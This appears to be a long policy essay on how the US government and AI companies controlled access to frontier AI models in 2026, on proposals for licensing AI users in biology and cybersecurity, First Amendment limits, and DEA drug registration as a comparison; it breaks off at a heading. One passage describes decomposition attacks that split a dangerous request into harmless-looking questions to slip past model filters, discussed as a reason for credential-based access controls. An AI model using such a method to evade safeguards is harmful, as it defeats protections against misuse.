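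OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, but much more narrowly than it had planned. At the government's request, it began with a limited preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20 government-approved organisations, which OpenAI did not name. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials were approving access customer by customer.

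OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders. It described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "Bad news" when he announced it. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI.

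The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Lifting the controls changed less for Mythos 5. Anthropic had restored it for the organisations approved on 26 June and was still coordinating with the government over access for its other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, so the government still had a part in choosing customers after the legal requirement ended.

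In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. It collects vulnerability reports from different industries and decides which are most urgent, so that defenders do not all search for the same flaws or fix trivial ones first. Gold Eagle does not itself approve AI customers. The Next Web describes it as a companion to the review framework, which covers the models powerful enough to find such flaws. The White House did not name the companies taking part in Gold Eagle or publish their terms.

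### "Voluntary"

CNBC reported that week, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were deciding which companies could have the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of Glasswing and Daybreak themselves. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases and that companies deal with it voluntarily. Quartz (2026) quotes the statement more fully: "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

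That statement is wrong about Anthropic in June. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, and Anthropic said that Mythos 5's return began with the government's approval. OpenAI's case is less clear, because it was under no directive and describes what it received as a request.

The Center for American Progress sees an implicit threat in the treatment of Anthropic, and calls the programme "voluntary" in name only. Nobody has produced evidence that an official threatened OpenAI. But OpenAI received its request two weeks after a competitor had lost its best products in a single evening, and its managers could see the risk of refusing without being told. They may also have shared some of the government's concern, or valued its goodwill for other reasons.

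A customer kept out of the preview was in the same position whichever account is right, but the word "voluntary" makes a large legal difference. The June directive was the government's most coercive act, yet it was easier to contest than the cooperation that followed. Legion could challenge the directive because Commerce had issued an order and named the statute behind it. A company missing from an informal list has no order to challenge, and each side can tell it that the other made the choice.

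### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the administration would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The June order had classified the tests but not the framework. Protect Democracy quotes an official as saying that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

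The next day officials went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national-security risk, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from various parts of the administration take part, and no single office is responsible. The sources could not say which organisations would qualify as trusted partners, or whether a foreign government could be one.

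Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some smaller laboratories feared customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Others thought that developers of open-weight models would gain from escaping the review. Both effects are possible, and a developer that cannot read the rules will struggle to judge which will be larger. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies have read the rules.

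People who seldom agree about regulation also objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer, who works on technology and innovation policy at the R Street Institute, attacked a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under civilian oversight, wanted governance "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". In September, more than two dozen groups from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote a letter asking for publication, Semafor reports.

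Meanwhile, the government's testing of AI models was moving towards the NSA, a more secretive agency. A Commerce Department unit evaluates models before release and shares information about them with the public, but Gizmodo reported in June that the White House had curbed it. By late August the NSA had a key role in the new programme. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

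Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms they accepted, and the process and criteria for granting access. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) reports that the White House cyber office said it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all, citing national security among its reasons.

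By then organisations were competing for places in the trusted-partner programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Organisations that wanted to join could not look up how to qualify.

### How the arrangement treats an applicant

Two water companies could run similar systems and face similar attackers, yet only one might become a trusted partner. Without published criteria, the other could not tell whether it had failed a test, whether officials had judged the first more important, or whether anyone had considered it at all. A journalist or a member of Congress who suspected favouritism could not tell either. Anthropic at least tells applicants what evidence to send.

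The second company would also have no date by which to expect an answer, because the 30-day limit in the executive order applies only to the government's own preview of a model. No provision requires officials to approve an organisation that meets a standard, explain why they left it out, or let an independent body review the decision. Apart from a constitutional claim, the company would have few grounds to sue.

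Although the government has approved the first water company, Anthropic and OpenAI can still turn it down under their own policies. Under the 2026 arrangement, an applicant needs approval from both the government and the provider, and may be rejected by either without learning why.

The scheme works best as a way to give organisations that run important systems time to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same model. Even a few weeks helps, but the scheme does not keep dangerous users out for long. OpenAI was free to offer GPT-5.6 broadly less than two weeks after the preview began, and from then on keeping those users out depended on the company's own filters and vetting. Limiting Mythos 5 to selected partners is a more lasting restriction.

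The framework has wide gaps. The order's tests measure hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology could fall below the threshold. The framework also leaves out open models, although Nolan notes that open-weight releases from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot worry Washington most. Including them would have done little to control who uses them, since anyone can download them.

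Legitimate users were harmed most in June, when the directive and its aftermath kept Fable from the public for more than two weeks. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Almost all of them were presumably harmless, so the rate of wrongful refusal was extreme, even if officials believed that the pause prevented something worse. The later partner lists spared ordinary users this disruption but burdened outsiders in a different way. Protect Democracy observes that independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way to become partners, although other people's security often depends on their code.

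### Public control without rules

Critics mainly fear that officials will use such power to reward friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election while denying it to the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. None of the critics has documented a case of a partner being chosen for political reasons, but that is weak reassurance when the list of partners and the criteria are both secret. A court also found in March that the Pentagon had set out to punish Anthropic, which gave people a reason not to rely on the administration's word alone.

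The events of 2026 support the objection that public control can be as arbitrary as private control. Officials took over part of the providers' discretion without accepting limits on how they would use it. OpenAI, a private company, promised to admit every verified American government body to its Blue tier, which gives applicants a rule they can read and rely on. The government's trusted-partner list has no such rule. A company seeking equal treatment would do better under OpenAI's approach, at least if the rule covered it.

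Public control brought some accountability that customers of a private company lack. Legion could challenge a government order in court, senators could demand information from the administration, and Protect Democracy could request the records under a law that would not have required a private company to answer. But the only result of that request so far is that the government has withheld sixty pages. Without published criteria, even a complete list of partners would not show whether officials had treated similar applicants alike.

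Defenders of discretion can fairly reply that nobody writing rules in advance would have anticipated the Amazon report. A law could allow for that by treating emergencies separately from ordinary applications. The Center for American Progress, for example, wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Under such a law, Commerce could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to justify the suspension soon afterwards. Choosing trusted partners is less urgent, so officials could do it under criteria written beforehand.

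The government has good security reasons to keep some things secret. Details of a working jailbreak would help attackers, the classified tests may reveal what the NSA knows, and a list of organisations holding a powerful hacking model would help anyone trying to steal it. Those reasons apply much less to the standard an organisation must meet to become a partner. The government could explain that a water company needs secure computers, a named person in charge and authority over the systems it tests. That would help an attacker very little, and it would show the company that was left out what it lacked.

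## Proposals to license or credential AI users

People were proposing licences for AI users by 2023, well before the US government began approving customers under criteria it would not publish. The proposals describe very different arrangements in similar terms. Under some, a public authority or a body acting under law would decide who may use a hazardous capability, and providers could not serve anyone else. Others would give providers a common standard for checking customers but let each provider decide whom to serve. If that standard is voluntary, a company can depart from it.

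### Licences from a public or outside body

A 2023 essay in TIME proposed limiting potentially dangerous AI systems to vetted and trained users. Its model was the American military, where service members must pass courses, apprenticeships or oral examinations before they drive a ship or fire a weapon. Vetting would reduce the risk from people who mean harm, and training would help those who might cause it through ignorance, such as a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to write a legal brief. For some work, including the design of biological agents, each user would have a unique identifier, like a driver's licence number, so that courts and police could trace misuse to a person. Organisations running especially powerful systems would need their own qualification.

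The essay suggested that national and state governments could become the qualifying agencies. It also said that firms might adopt qualifications for business reasons without any law, in which case the qualifications would not be a user licence. It did not list criteria or settle whether an agency could refuse someone who had passed. TIME acknowledged that qualifications could shut some people out and might only complicate matters for someone intent on harm. It recommended starting with pilot schemes and records of actual AI harms, which would at least help show what a course should teach.

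The "AI driver's licence" is a simpler proposal that would require five to twelve hours of online study, an exam and proof of identity. An international standards body such as the ISO would set the requirements. Independent organisations would run the exam and issue the licence. Governments would audit these organisations and penalise companies that served unlicensed customers. The licence would be public even though private organisations issued it, because the law would require users to have one. It would also be close to a mandatory-issue licence, since passing the exam would be enough to get one.

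Such a licence would treat applicants alike but do little to stop dangerous ones, because its advocates left out background checks to keep it cheap and quick. It is also poorly suited to covering hazardous capabilities. It would apply to systems in the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act, which is largely about sensitive applications such as healthcare and law enforcement, so a model that is very good at finding software flaws could fall outside it.

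Anthropic's choice of partners for Project Glasswing prompted another argument for public control. An American company that adopts a simple rule, such as serving credible defenders first, will probably think of the firms that run infrastructure for American consumers, while someone in a smaller country may think their own government's cybersecurity agency has a better claim. If the company prefers democracies, it must decide which governments count and what to do when an ally stops being one. Proponents conclude that no private firm has the legitimacy to answer such questions. They want an outside body to write the criteria and an independent, democratically accountable regulator to oversee the decisions.

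The argument is a good reason for a company not to decide alone, but it also creates a problem for licensing. If "credible defender" is a political judgement, officials cannot reduce it to a checklist, and an American regulator may have the same national bias as an American company. It is easier to write neutral criteria for whether an applicant is safe than for who most deserves early access. The argument is also not a full proposal for a user licence, because it includes no process for an individual applicant to get permission.

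In *The Uncleared Lab*, Huff proposes vetting individuals, which is much closer to a licence. Under an American policy that took effect in 2025, institutions review dangerous biology experiments before they begin, but the policy does not vet the scientists who do them. The one federal programme that checks individuals covers a fixed list of known pathogens and toxins. Huff would instead base vetting on what the work could lead to. The vetting would apply to people who make a pandemic-capable pathogen more transmissible or lethal, who build a self-propagating agent from synthetic parts, or who build or operate the most capable biological design tools. Including the last group would make the scheme a licence for some AI users.

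Applicants would face a deeper investigation than the existing programme requires, followed by continuous evaluation. Huff justifies the continued checks by citing the 2001 anthrax attack, in which contaminated letters killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the letters. The evidence remains contested and Huff does not accept the conclusion, but if the FBI was right, the killer had already passed the government's vetting.

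Huff's scheme would publish its triggers, let applicants see and rebut adverse information, provide an appeals channel, and expire unless lawmakers renewed it. This would give applicants far more protection than the 2026 trusted-partner list did. The licence would still be largely discretionary, since an investigator must judge whether a person is trustworthy. The government would enforce the scheme through conditions on federal funding and on work in the highest-containment laboratories, so it would not reach someone using a design tool at home with private money. Huff puts confidence in the design at about 65 out of 100, lower than confidence in the description of the problem.

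SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls for a national standard to replace companies' differing policies. By default, the standard would keep advanced biological capabilities away from unverified users. SecureBio does not specify who would vet applicants, so the result could be a government licence or private vetting to a common standard.

### What Congress was considering

The AI bills that made news in the second half of 2026 mostly concerned models and the companies that build them. In July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block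 unsafe models. Anthropic proposed a similar power for when a model poses an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

Other proposals were broader. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes legislation that would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Such a department could license users if Congress gave it that job. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had released a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks.

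A power to block models cannot replace a user licence because, like a developer licence, it lets the provider choose its customers. An official could use a threshold of 50 casualties to decide when to block a model, but a start-up would still not know what it had to show to use one.

### Common standards for private vetting

The most detailed proposals come from biology, and most of them leave decisions about access to private organizations. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. It covers AI tools trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. Developers would assign each tool to one of four risk levels and check users more strictly at higher levels. They would also be stricter with users who want to download the whole model than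 with those who use it through an API, where the developer keeps control.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
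| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

A user counts as identifiable and legitimate after passing an automated check of an email address or phone number and showing some link to a relevant institution or group. Membership or a "reasonable explanation of affiliation" can replace a university email address. Users who must also have a reason for access go through a stricter identity check, such as a video call or government ID, and show that they belong to the scientific community. Publications or conference appearances can show this, and the developer can again accept a reasonable explanation if other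 evidence falls short. The developer checks a specific project by looking at documents such as a grant or contacting a colleague who knows the plans.

Carter and Butchello want platforms to apply transparent criteria consistently, but they describe their checks as guidance and say decisions will ultimately depend on good-faith judgement. The framework therefore standardises private vetting without creating a licence. Two developers could follow it faithfully and still disagree about the same applicant's explanation.

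*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions vet users. The proposal borrows from the rules against money laundering, under which banks verify customers and then watch for suspicious transactions. A scientist would apply through a university, company laboratory or similar employer, which would confirm the person's identity and vouch for the proposed use. The organisation hosting the AI tool would keep a list of institutions it trusts and set stricter requirements for riskier tools. It would refuse anyone on certain government lists, such as the Treasury's sanctions list, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

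After approval, the host would compare the tool's outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions and monitor each user's behaviour over time. Someone designing an influenza vaccine might trigger an alert by producing sequences that resemble viral proteins, but a reviewer would see that the sequences fit the stated project. The same sequences would look suspicious from someone who had claimed to study mitochondria. A person must review the evidence before the host suspends anyone, so one false alarm should not end a scientist's access.

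Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of the people and institutions they exclude, so that someone who misuses one tool cannot move to another. This would strengthen enforcement but also spread one host's mistaken exclusions to the rest. Independent appeals are much more important with a shared blacklist, but Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review timelines to whoever adopts the scheme.

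Feldman and colleagues' basic scheme needs no new law and lets institutions and hosts decide who gets access. They also sketch a federal version for the riskiest models, in which an agency would keep a register of such models and vet the researchers who want to use them. Hosts would continue to monitor use. If the law required the agency's approval, that approval would be a public user licence. They consider the federal version the hardest option to carry out because it would need money, infrastructure and permanent staff.

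Most of these schemes treat access to a tool as a single permission. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) instead proposes separate permissions for different kinds of answers. In its example from pathogen biology, anyone could get basic knowledge, users who passed an identity check could get protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR, and users with a biosafety certificate could get answers about viral surface proteins. As the model produced an answer, software would identify the answer's category and check whether the user held the matching credential.

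Wybitul's system is meant to stop *decomposition attacks*, in which someone splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions. A filter would block a request to explain how to help a virus escape the immune system, but might allow a series of questions about which viral proteins antibodies recognise. Under Wybitul's system, the attacker would need a real credential for those questions too.

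Wybitul argues that such a system can reduce wrongful refusals without weakening safety if providers ask for credentials only where they would otherwise refuse everyone. Using it to block more attackers does burden legitimate users, but Wybitul suggests that this burden is small in biology. Even a crude system that demanded verification for every pathogen question would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries, and an identity check can cost less than $2 per user. The 0.85% estimate does not account for how hard it is to get a biosafety certificate. Nobody had tested the proposed sorting of answers into risk categories.

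Under this system the provider chooses the categories and decides which certificates to accept, even when a government issues them. But the same design could support a public licence. A regulator could license a virologist for one category of biology without also giving her access to help with hacking.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also proposes that companies verify virologists and other researchers before giving them access to hazardous capabilities. It favours holding developers legally liable over licensing them, because good safeguards can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. This objection is weaker against user licences, because an agency can check a person's identity and employment without understanding the latest safeguards, though it would need expert help to decide which capabilities require a licence.

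### A public board for dangerous data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) would give a public body more authority, but over data for training AI models rather than the use of finished ones. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data. Most biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 covers general sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers data on properties such as the ability to jump between species, and level 3 covers properties such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans. Level 4 covers variants from potentially pandemic families that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains.

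The checks become stricter with each level, starting with managed access at level 1, then adding accredited identity and approval of the specific use, and ending with pre-screening at level 4. At the top two levels, scientists would run their code on the data inside a secure computing system and could take out only results that had passed a check.

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules, which would bind privately funded scientists as well as those with federal grants. Researchers would classify their own data first, and institutional or regional committees would review their choices. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules objective enough to treat like cases alike, a guaranteed timeline for decisions and an appeal to a neutral body. They cite the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, whose committees can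 take months to decide who may see human genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured research.

This proposal does more for equal treatment than any other discussed here. The board's procedures could be adapted for AI users, but its classifications could not be used unchanged, because it is easier to define what a dataset contains than why a person is asking a model for help.

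| Proposal | Who would decide on access | Is it a public user licence? |
|---|---|---|
| TIME essay | Government agencies or professional bodies | Only if the law makes it compulsory |
| AI driver's licence | Independent examiners under public rules | Yes |
| Accountable body after Glasswing | An outside regulator would oversee decisions | Not yet, as it has no procedure for applicants |
| Huff | Government investigators | Yes, for a narrow group of biologists |
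| SecureBio | Left open | Possibly |
| Carter and Butchello | The tool's developer or platform | No |
| Feldman and colleagues | The applicant's institution and the host | Only in the optional federal version |
| Wybitul | The provider, relying on outside credentials | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The provider | No |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Committees and data hosts under a public board's rules | No, because it covers data |

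### One virologist, two answers

A hypothetical virologist has left her university and now works alone on vaccine design. She has a publication record and belongs to a professional society, but has no employer or grant. She wants to use a tool that predicts how mutations change a dangerous virus. Its developer trained it on pathogen genomes and validated it with new experiments, which puts it at the NTI framework's highest risk level.

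To get API access under that framework, she must be an identifiable, legitimate user with a reason for access. She proves her identity on a video call or with a passport. Her society membership can show a link to a relevant group, and her publications show that she belongs to the scientific community. She also explains her vaccine work and completes a training module if one exists. A developer following the guidance could approve her without any university's help. Downloading the full model would be harder, because she would need evidence of a specific project and has no grant or institution to confirm her plans.

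Under *Know Your Scientist*, a researcher cannot apply on her own and must persuade an institution that the tool's host trusts to sponsor her. The sponsor must vet her and her project, oversee her work and risk its own standing if she misuses the tool. Her old department might decline because it gains little and does not want the responsibility. Feldman and colleagues would treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further signal of risk, so the department's decision could count against her elsewhere even if it had no concerns about her or her project.

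The same scientist can therefore get API access under one scheme and be excluded under the other, although nobody has found her dangerous. The sponsorship rule has a security benefit, because a supervising colleague may notice something that a stranger reading her publications would miss. The NTI route is easier for a convincing liar to get through. Neither scheme entitles her to approval, even if she meets the criteria.

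### The disadvantage of working alone

Carter and Butchello recognise that tests of legitimacy often favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Wybitul notes a related problem, that some certificates are not available in every country, and suggests that providers offer manual approval until local authorities can help. A public licence would have the same bias if it copied these criteria.

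Feldman and colleagues reply that people outside institutions have little reason to use tools that can design a pandemic agent. Most biological designs are useless until someone tests them in a laboratory, which generally requires an employer or a formal collaboration. This is a fair reason to demand more evidence before granting access to the most dangerous tools. The argument is weaker for computational biologists, since a laboratory elsewhere may test their predictions later. Employment also doesn't prove good intentions. Feldman and colleagues concede that a hostile state could set up a front institution, and that no access control system fully solves the problem of insiders.

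The NTI framework allows for flexibility by having a person rather than a computer weigh unusual evidence. That would help the independent virologist, but it restores some of the discretion that licensing is supposed to limit. A confident applicant with good English may fare better than an equally qualified applicant who is less confident or less fluent. An authority could reduce this by listing several acceptable kinds of proof in advance, so that an applicant without an employer knows what she can submit instead.

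Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a secure computing platform so that small laboratories can comply with the data rules. Without similar help, a user licence could be formally open to everyone but affordable mainly to large organisations.

Some scientists may avoid a government licence even if they qualify. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that researchers might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their interests would make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. Foreign researchers might also not trust a platform run by the US government. Private vetting also collects names, but a public register would give them to the government, which awards grants and enforces the law.

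### Models that nobody can check at the door

None of the checks works on a dangerous open-weight model. Users can also remove its built-in safeguards and pass copies to others, and the developer cannot recall the model. Feldman and colleagues accept that access controls fail in this case and say that developers who want to protect a tool must not release it.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement against releasing the parameters of any AI as capable as an expert virologist. They compare this with the treaty against biological weapons and think rival states would share an interest in keeping such models from terrorists. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the US government could use funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable biological models on hosted systems. Both measures would restrict developers, so a user licence is not enough by itself.

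Controlling data is another partial answer. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, an AI model of genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and that the model then performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Researchers later gave it some of the missing data, which improved its predictions, including those about COVID-19 variants that escape immunity. If the necessary data were hard to get, an open model would be less dangerous because attackers could not easily restore the missing ability. This works only for data that is not already public. It also depends on models not learning the same skills from less sensitive material. If they did, Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise their levels.

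These remedies fit biology better than cybersecurity. Developers can leave specialised virus data out of a model, but the knowledge needed to find software flaws overlaps heavily with that needed to write and repair software. Licensing would probably help against hacking only while the best hosted models remained ahead of those anyone could download. Defenders could use that time only if they got their licences quickly.

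### Licensing as a restraint on speech

In the United States, a user licence could also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits government restrictions on speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, which prevents speech before it happens. A law that requires a biologist to get permission before a model may answer her questions could look like one. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines this problem for rules that restrict model releases or API access, and much of its reasoning would apply to user licences.

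In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reviewed a licensing system that required exhibitors to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. The Court held that the procedure gave exhibitors too little protection, partly because it did not assure them a prompt decision by a judge. Mark and Scher derive four requirements from this and later cases for a licensing scheme that restricts speech. It must have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal.

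*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerned an Ohio city that let its mayor grant or refuse permits for newspaper racks on public property without adequate standards. The Supreme Court objected to this discretion because a mayor could use it to punish a critical newspaper and give some other reason. An editor who feared this might soften the paper's coverage before the mayor had refused anything. The newspaper could therefore challenge the law without first applying for a permit. An AI licensing law that let officials turn down applicants at will could face a similar challenge if courts treated access to AI models as a matter of speech.

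It is unsettled whether requiring a license to use a language model would restrict speech protected by the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects text a person creates with a model, as an amplified form of that person's own speech. They doubt that courts would give the model itself speech rights. A user might instead claim a right to receive information, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail. Mark and Scher do not think having an audience is enough to make a model's output speech, just as hearing a tree fall does not make the crash speech. But a biologist who asks a model a question and uses the answer in her own article has a stronger claim than someone who merely hears a sound.

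If AI answers do count as speech, courts would apply their strictest test to a law that singles out particular subjects, as a licence for answers about virology probably would. The government would need to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. Preventing a pandemic is a compelling interest, but a licence that also covered school biology would be too broad. Mark and Scher find support for a narrow rule in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in conflict resolution without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

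The government has a better chance in court when it regulates what software does. According to Mark and Scher, courts have frequently upheld restrictions on computer code, and one upheld an indictment for illegally exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions. A licence to let an AI agent break into a company's servers would mainly regulate conduct, so it should be easier to defend than a licence to read about viral proteins. If a court found that a rule was content-neutral and limited only the time, place or manner of speech, the government would not have to provide all the safeguards from *Freedman*.

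These limits apply to government, so OpenAI can keep a contract clause that lets it end access "in its sole discretion". A public agency that gave itself the same power over protected speech would risk a lawsuit. A public scheme would therefore have to adopt some of the protections that Huff and Bloomfield and colleagues recommend and that many of the other proposals leave vague.

The burden of proof could be the hardest requirement for a security agency to accept. If officials refused an applicant because of secret intelligence, they might have to justify the refusal to a judge. They would then have to disclose enough evidence to win, or risk the judge ordering them to license someone they believed was dangerous.

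## Controlled drugs: registration that leaves sellers free to refuse

The United States has licensed people to handle dangerous drugs since 1971, when the Controlled Substances Act took effect. The Act puts the Attorney General in charge, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) administers it. A doctor, pharmacy, wholesaler or laboratory that wants to handle a controlled drug needs a DEA *registration*, which is close to a user licence. As with hazardous AI capabilities, good and bad customers want the same thing. For example, a patient recovering from surgery and a street dealer may both want oxycodone.

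### Who must register

According to DEA's *Administrative Actions*, the duty to register covers every business that imports, exports, makes or distributes controlled drugs, and every practitioner licensed to prescribe or dispense them. Civic Source's *21 U.S.C. § 822* lists the people who don't need to register: a registrant's employees doing their normal jobs, carriers and warehouse staff, and patients. DEA therefore vets the professionals, who decide case by case which patients should have these drugs, rather than the tens of millions of people who take them. An AI authority could copy this by licensing a security firm and holding it responsible for its staff.

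The Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II drugs, such as oxycodone, also have a high potential for abuse but have an accepted medical use. The potential for abuse falls from Schedule II to Schedule V. The schedule and the applicant's line of work determine how hard it is to get a registration. The table follows the current text of the law in PolicyRisk's *§823 Registration Requirements* (2026).

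| Applicant | When the government must register the applicant |
|---|---|
| Maker of Schedule I or II drugs | If it finds that registration is consistent with the public interest and with US treaty obligations |
| Maker of Schedule III to V drugs, or distributor of any controlled drug | Unless it finds that registration is inconsistent with the public interest |
| Doctor or pharmacy dispensing Schedule II to V drugs | If state law authorises the applicant, unless it finds that registration is inconsistent with the public interest |
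| Researcher using Schedule I drugs, by the ordinary route | If the health secretary approves the researcher and the study, unless one of the legal grounds for revocation applies |

All four rules use the word "shall", as a mandatory-issue licence would, but most of them make registration depend on "the public interest". For a doctor, the law lists five factors: the state licensing board's recommendation, experience with controlled drugs, drug-related convictions, compliance with drug laws, and "such other conduct which may threaten the public health and safety". An applicant can check the first four against her own record, but the fifth could cover a great deal. The federal appeals court in Washington has also held that DEA need not make findings on every factor and may give each whatever weight it thinks appropriate. A doctor who has read all the criteria may therefore still be unable to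 predict a close decision.

### How DEA refuses or removes someone

Before DEA denies an application or revokes a registration, it must serve an *order to show cause*, which states its reasons and cites the laws it believes the person broke. According to PolicyRisk's *§824 Denial, Revocation, or Suspension of Registration* (2026), the order must also set a hearing at least 30 days after the person receives it and offer them a chance to submit a plan to correct the problems. The grounds for revocation are a false application, a drug felony, loss of state authority, acts against the public interest, and exclusion from federal health programmes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises anything comparable to applicants rejected from its programme.

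An administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside the agency, takes evidence and recommends an outcome. DEA's head makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. The registrant can then ask a federal court to review the decision, but the court must accept DEA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, even if the judges would have weighed that evidence differently.

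In an emergency, DEA can suspend a registration immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. It must find a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious injury or drug abuse will occur without the suspension. There was no comparable division between emergencies and ordinary cases when the Commerce Department shut off Claude Fable 5.

The procedure is much slower than the statute's 30 days might suggest. PolicyRisk's *DEA Revokes Beverly Hills Doc's License Over Safety Risks* describes the case of David Bockoff, a doctor DEA suspended in October 2022. He had a hearing in January 2023 and the judge made a recommendation that May, but DEA did not publish its final decision to revoke until February 2025. If DEA had been wrong about him, he would have lost more than two years of practice with these drugs. Delay can also favour a dangerous registrant, because an order to show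 cause does not by itself stop anyone from handling drugs. DEA published *Hovic Pharmacy; Decision and Order* (2025) four years after it sent the Houston pharmacy an order to show cause.

Many cases never reach a hearing. A person who doesn't request one within 30 days generally loses the right to it, as DEA explained when it revoked one registrant's permissions in two states. PolicyRisk's *Texas Pharmacy Shut Out of Controlled Substances by DEA* describes an applicant that missed the deadline. The evidence against the applicant was fairly strong. Customers had paid cash for 492 of 575 controlled-drug prescriptions, and 42 prescriptions for six people were essentially identical.

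DEA rarely uses these powers. The U.S. Department of Justice counts more than 2.2 million registrants, and the number is growing by about 3% a year. In the 2025 fiscal year, DEA started a record 176 actions against registrants: 135 orders to show cause and 41 immediate suspensions. That is about one action for every 12,500 registrants. DEA (2026) lists 38 decisions in individual cases between May and 9 October 2026, including one against a dentist that it withdrew within two months. Neither figure shows how many new applicants DEA refused.

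AI Analytics' *DEA Federal Register actions*, a compilation of government notices, counts 1,232 enforcement decisions since 1994. More people than that have lost a registration, because some surrender it while under investigation. AI Analytics notes that a surrender usually has the same practical effect as a revocation but does not produce the same public record.

### What a registration proves

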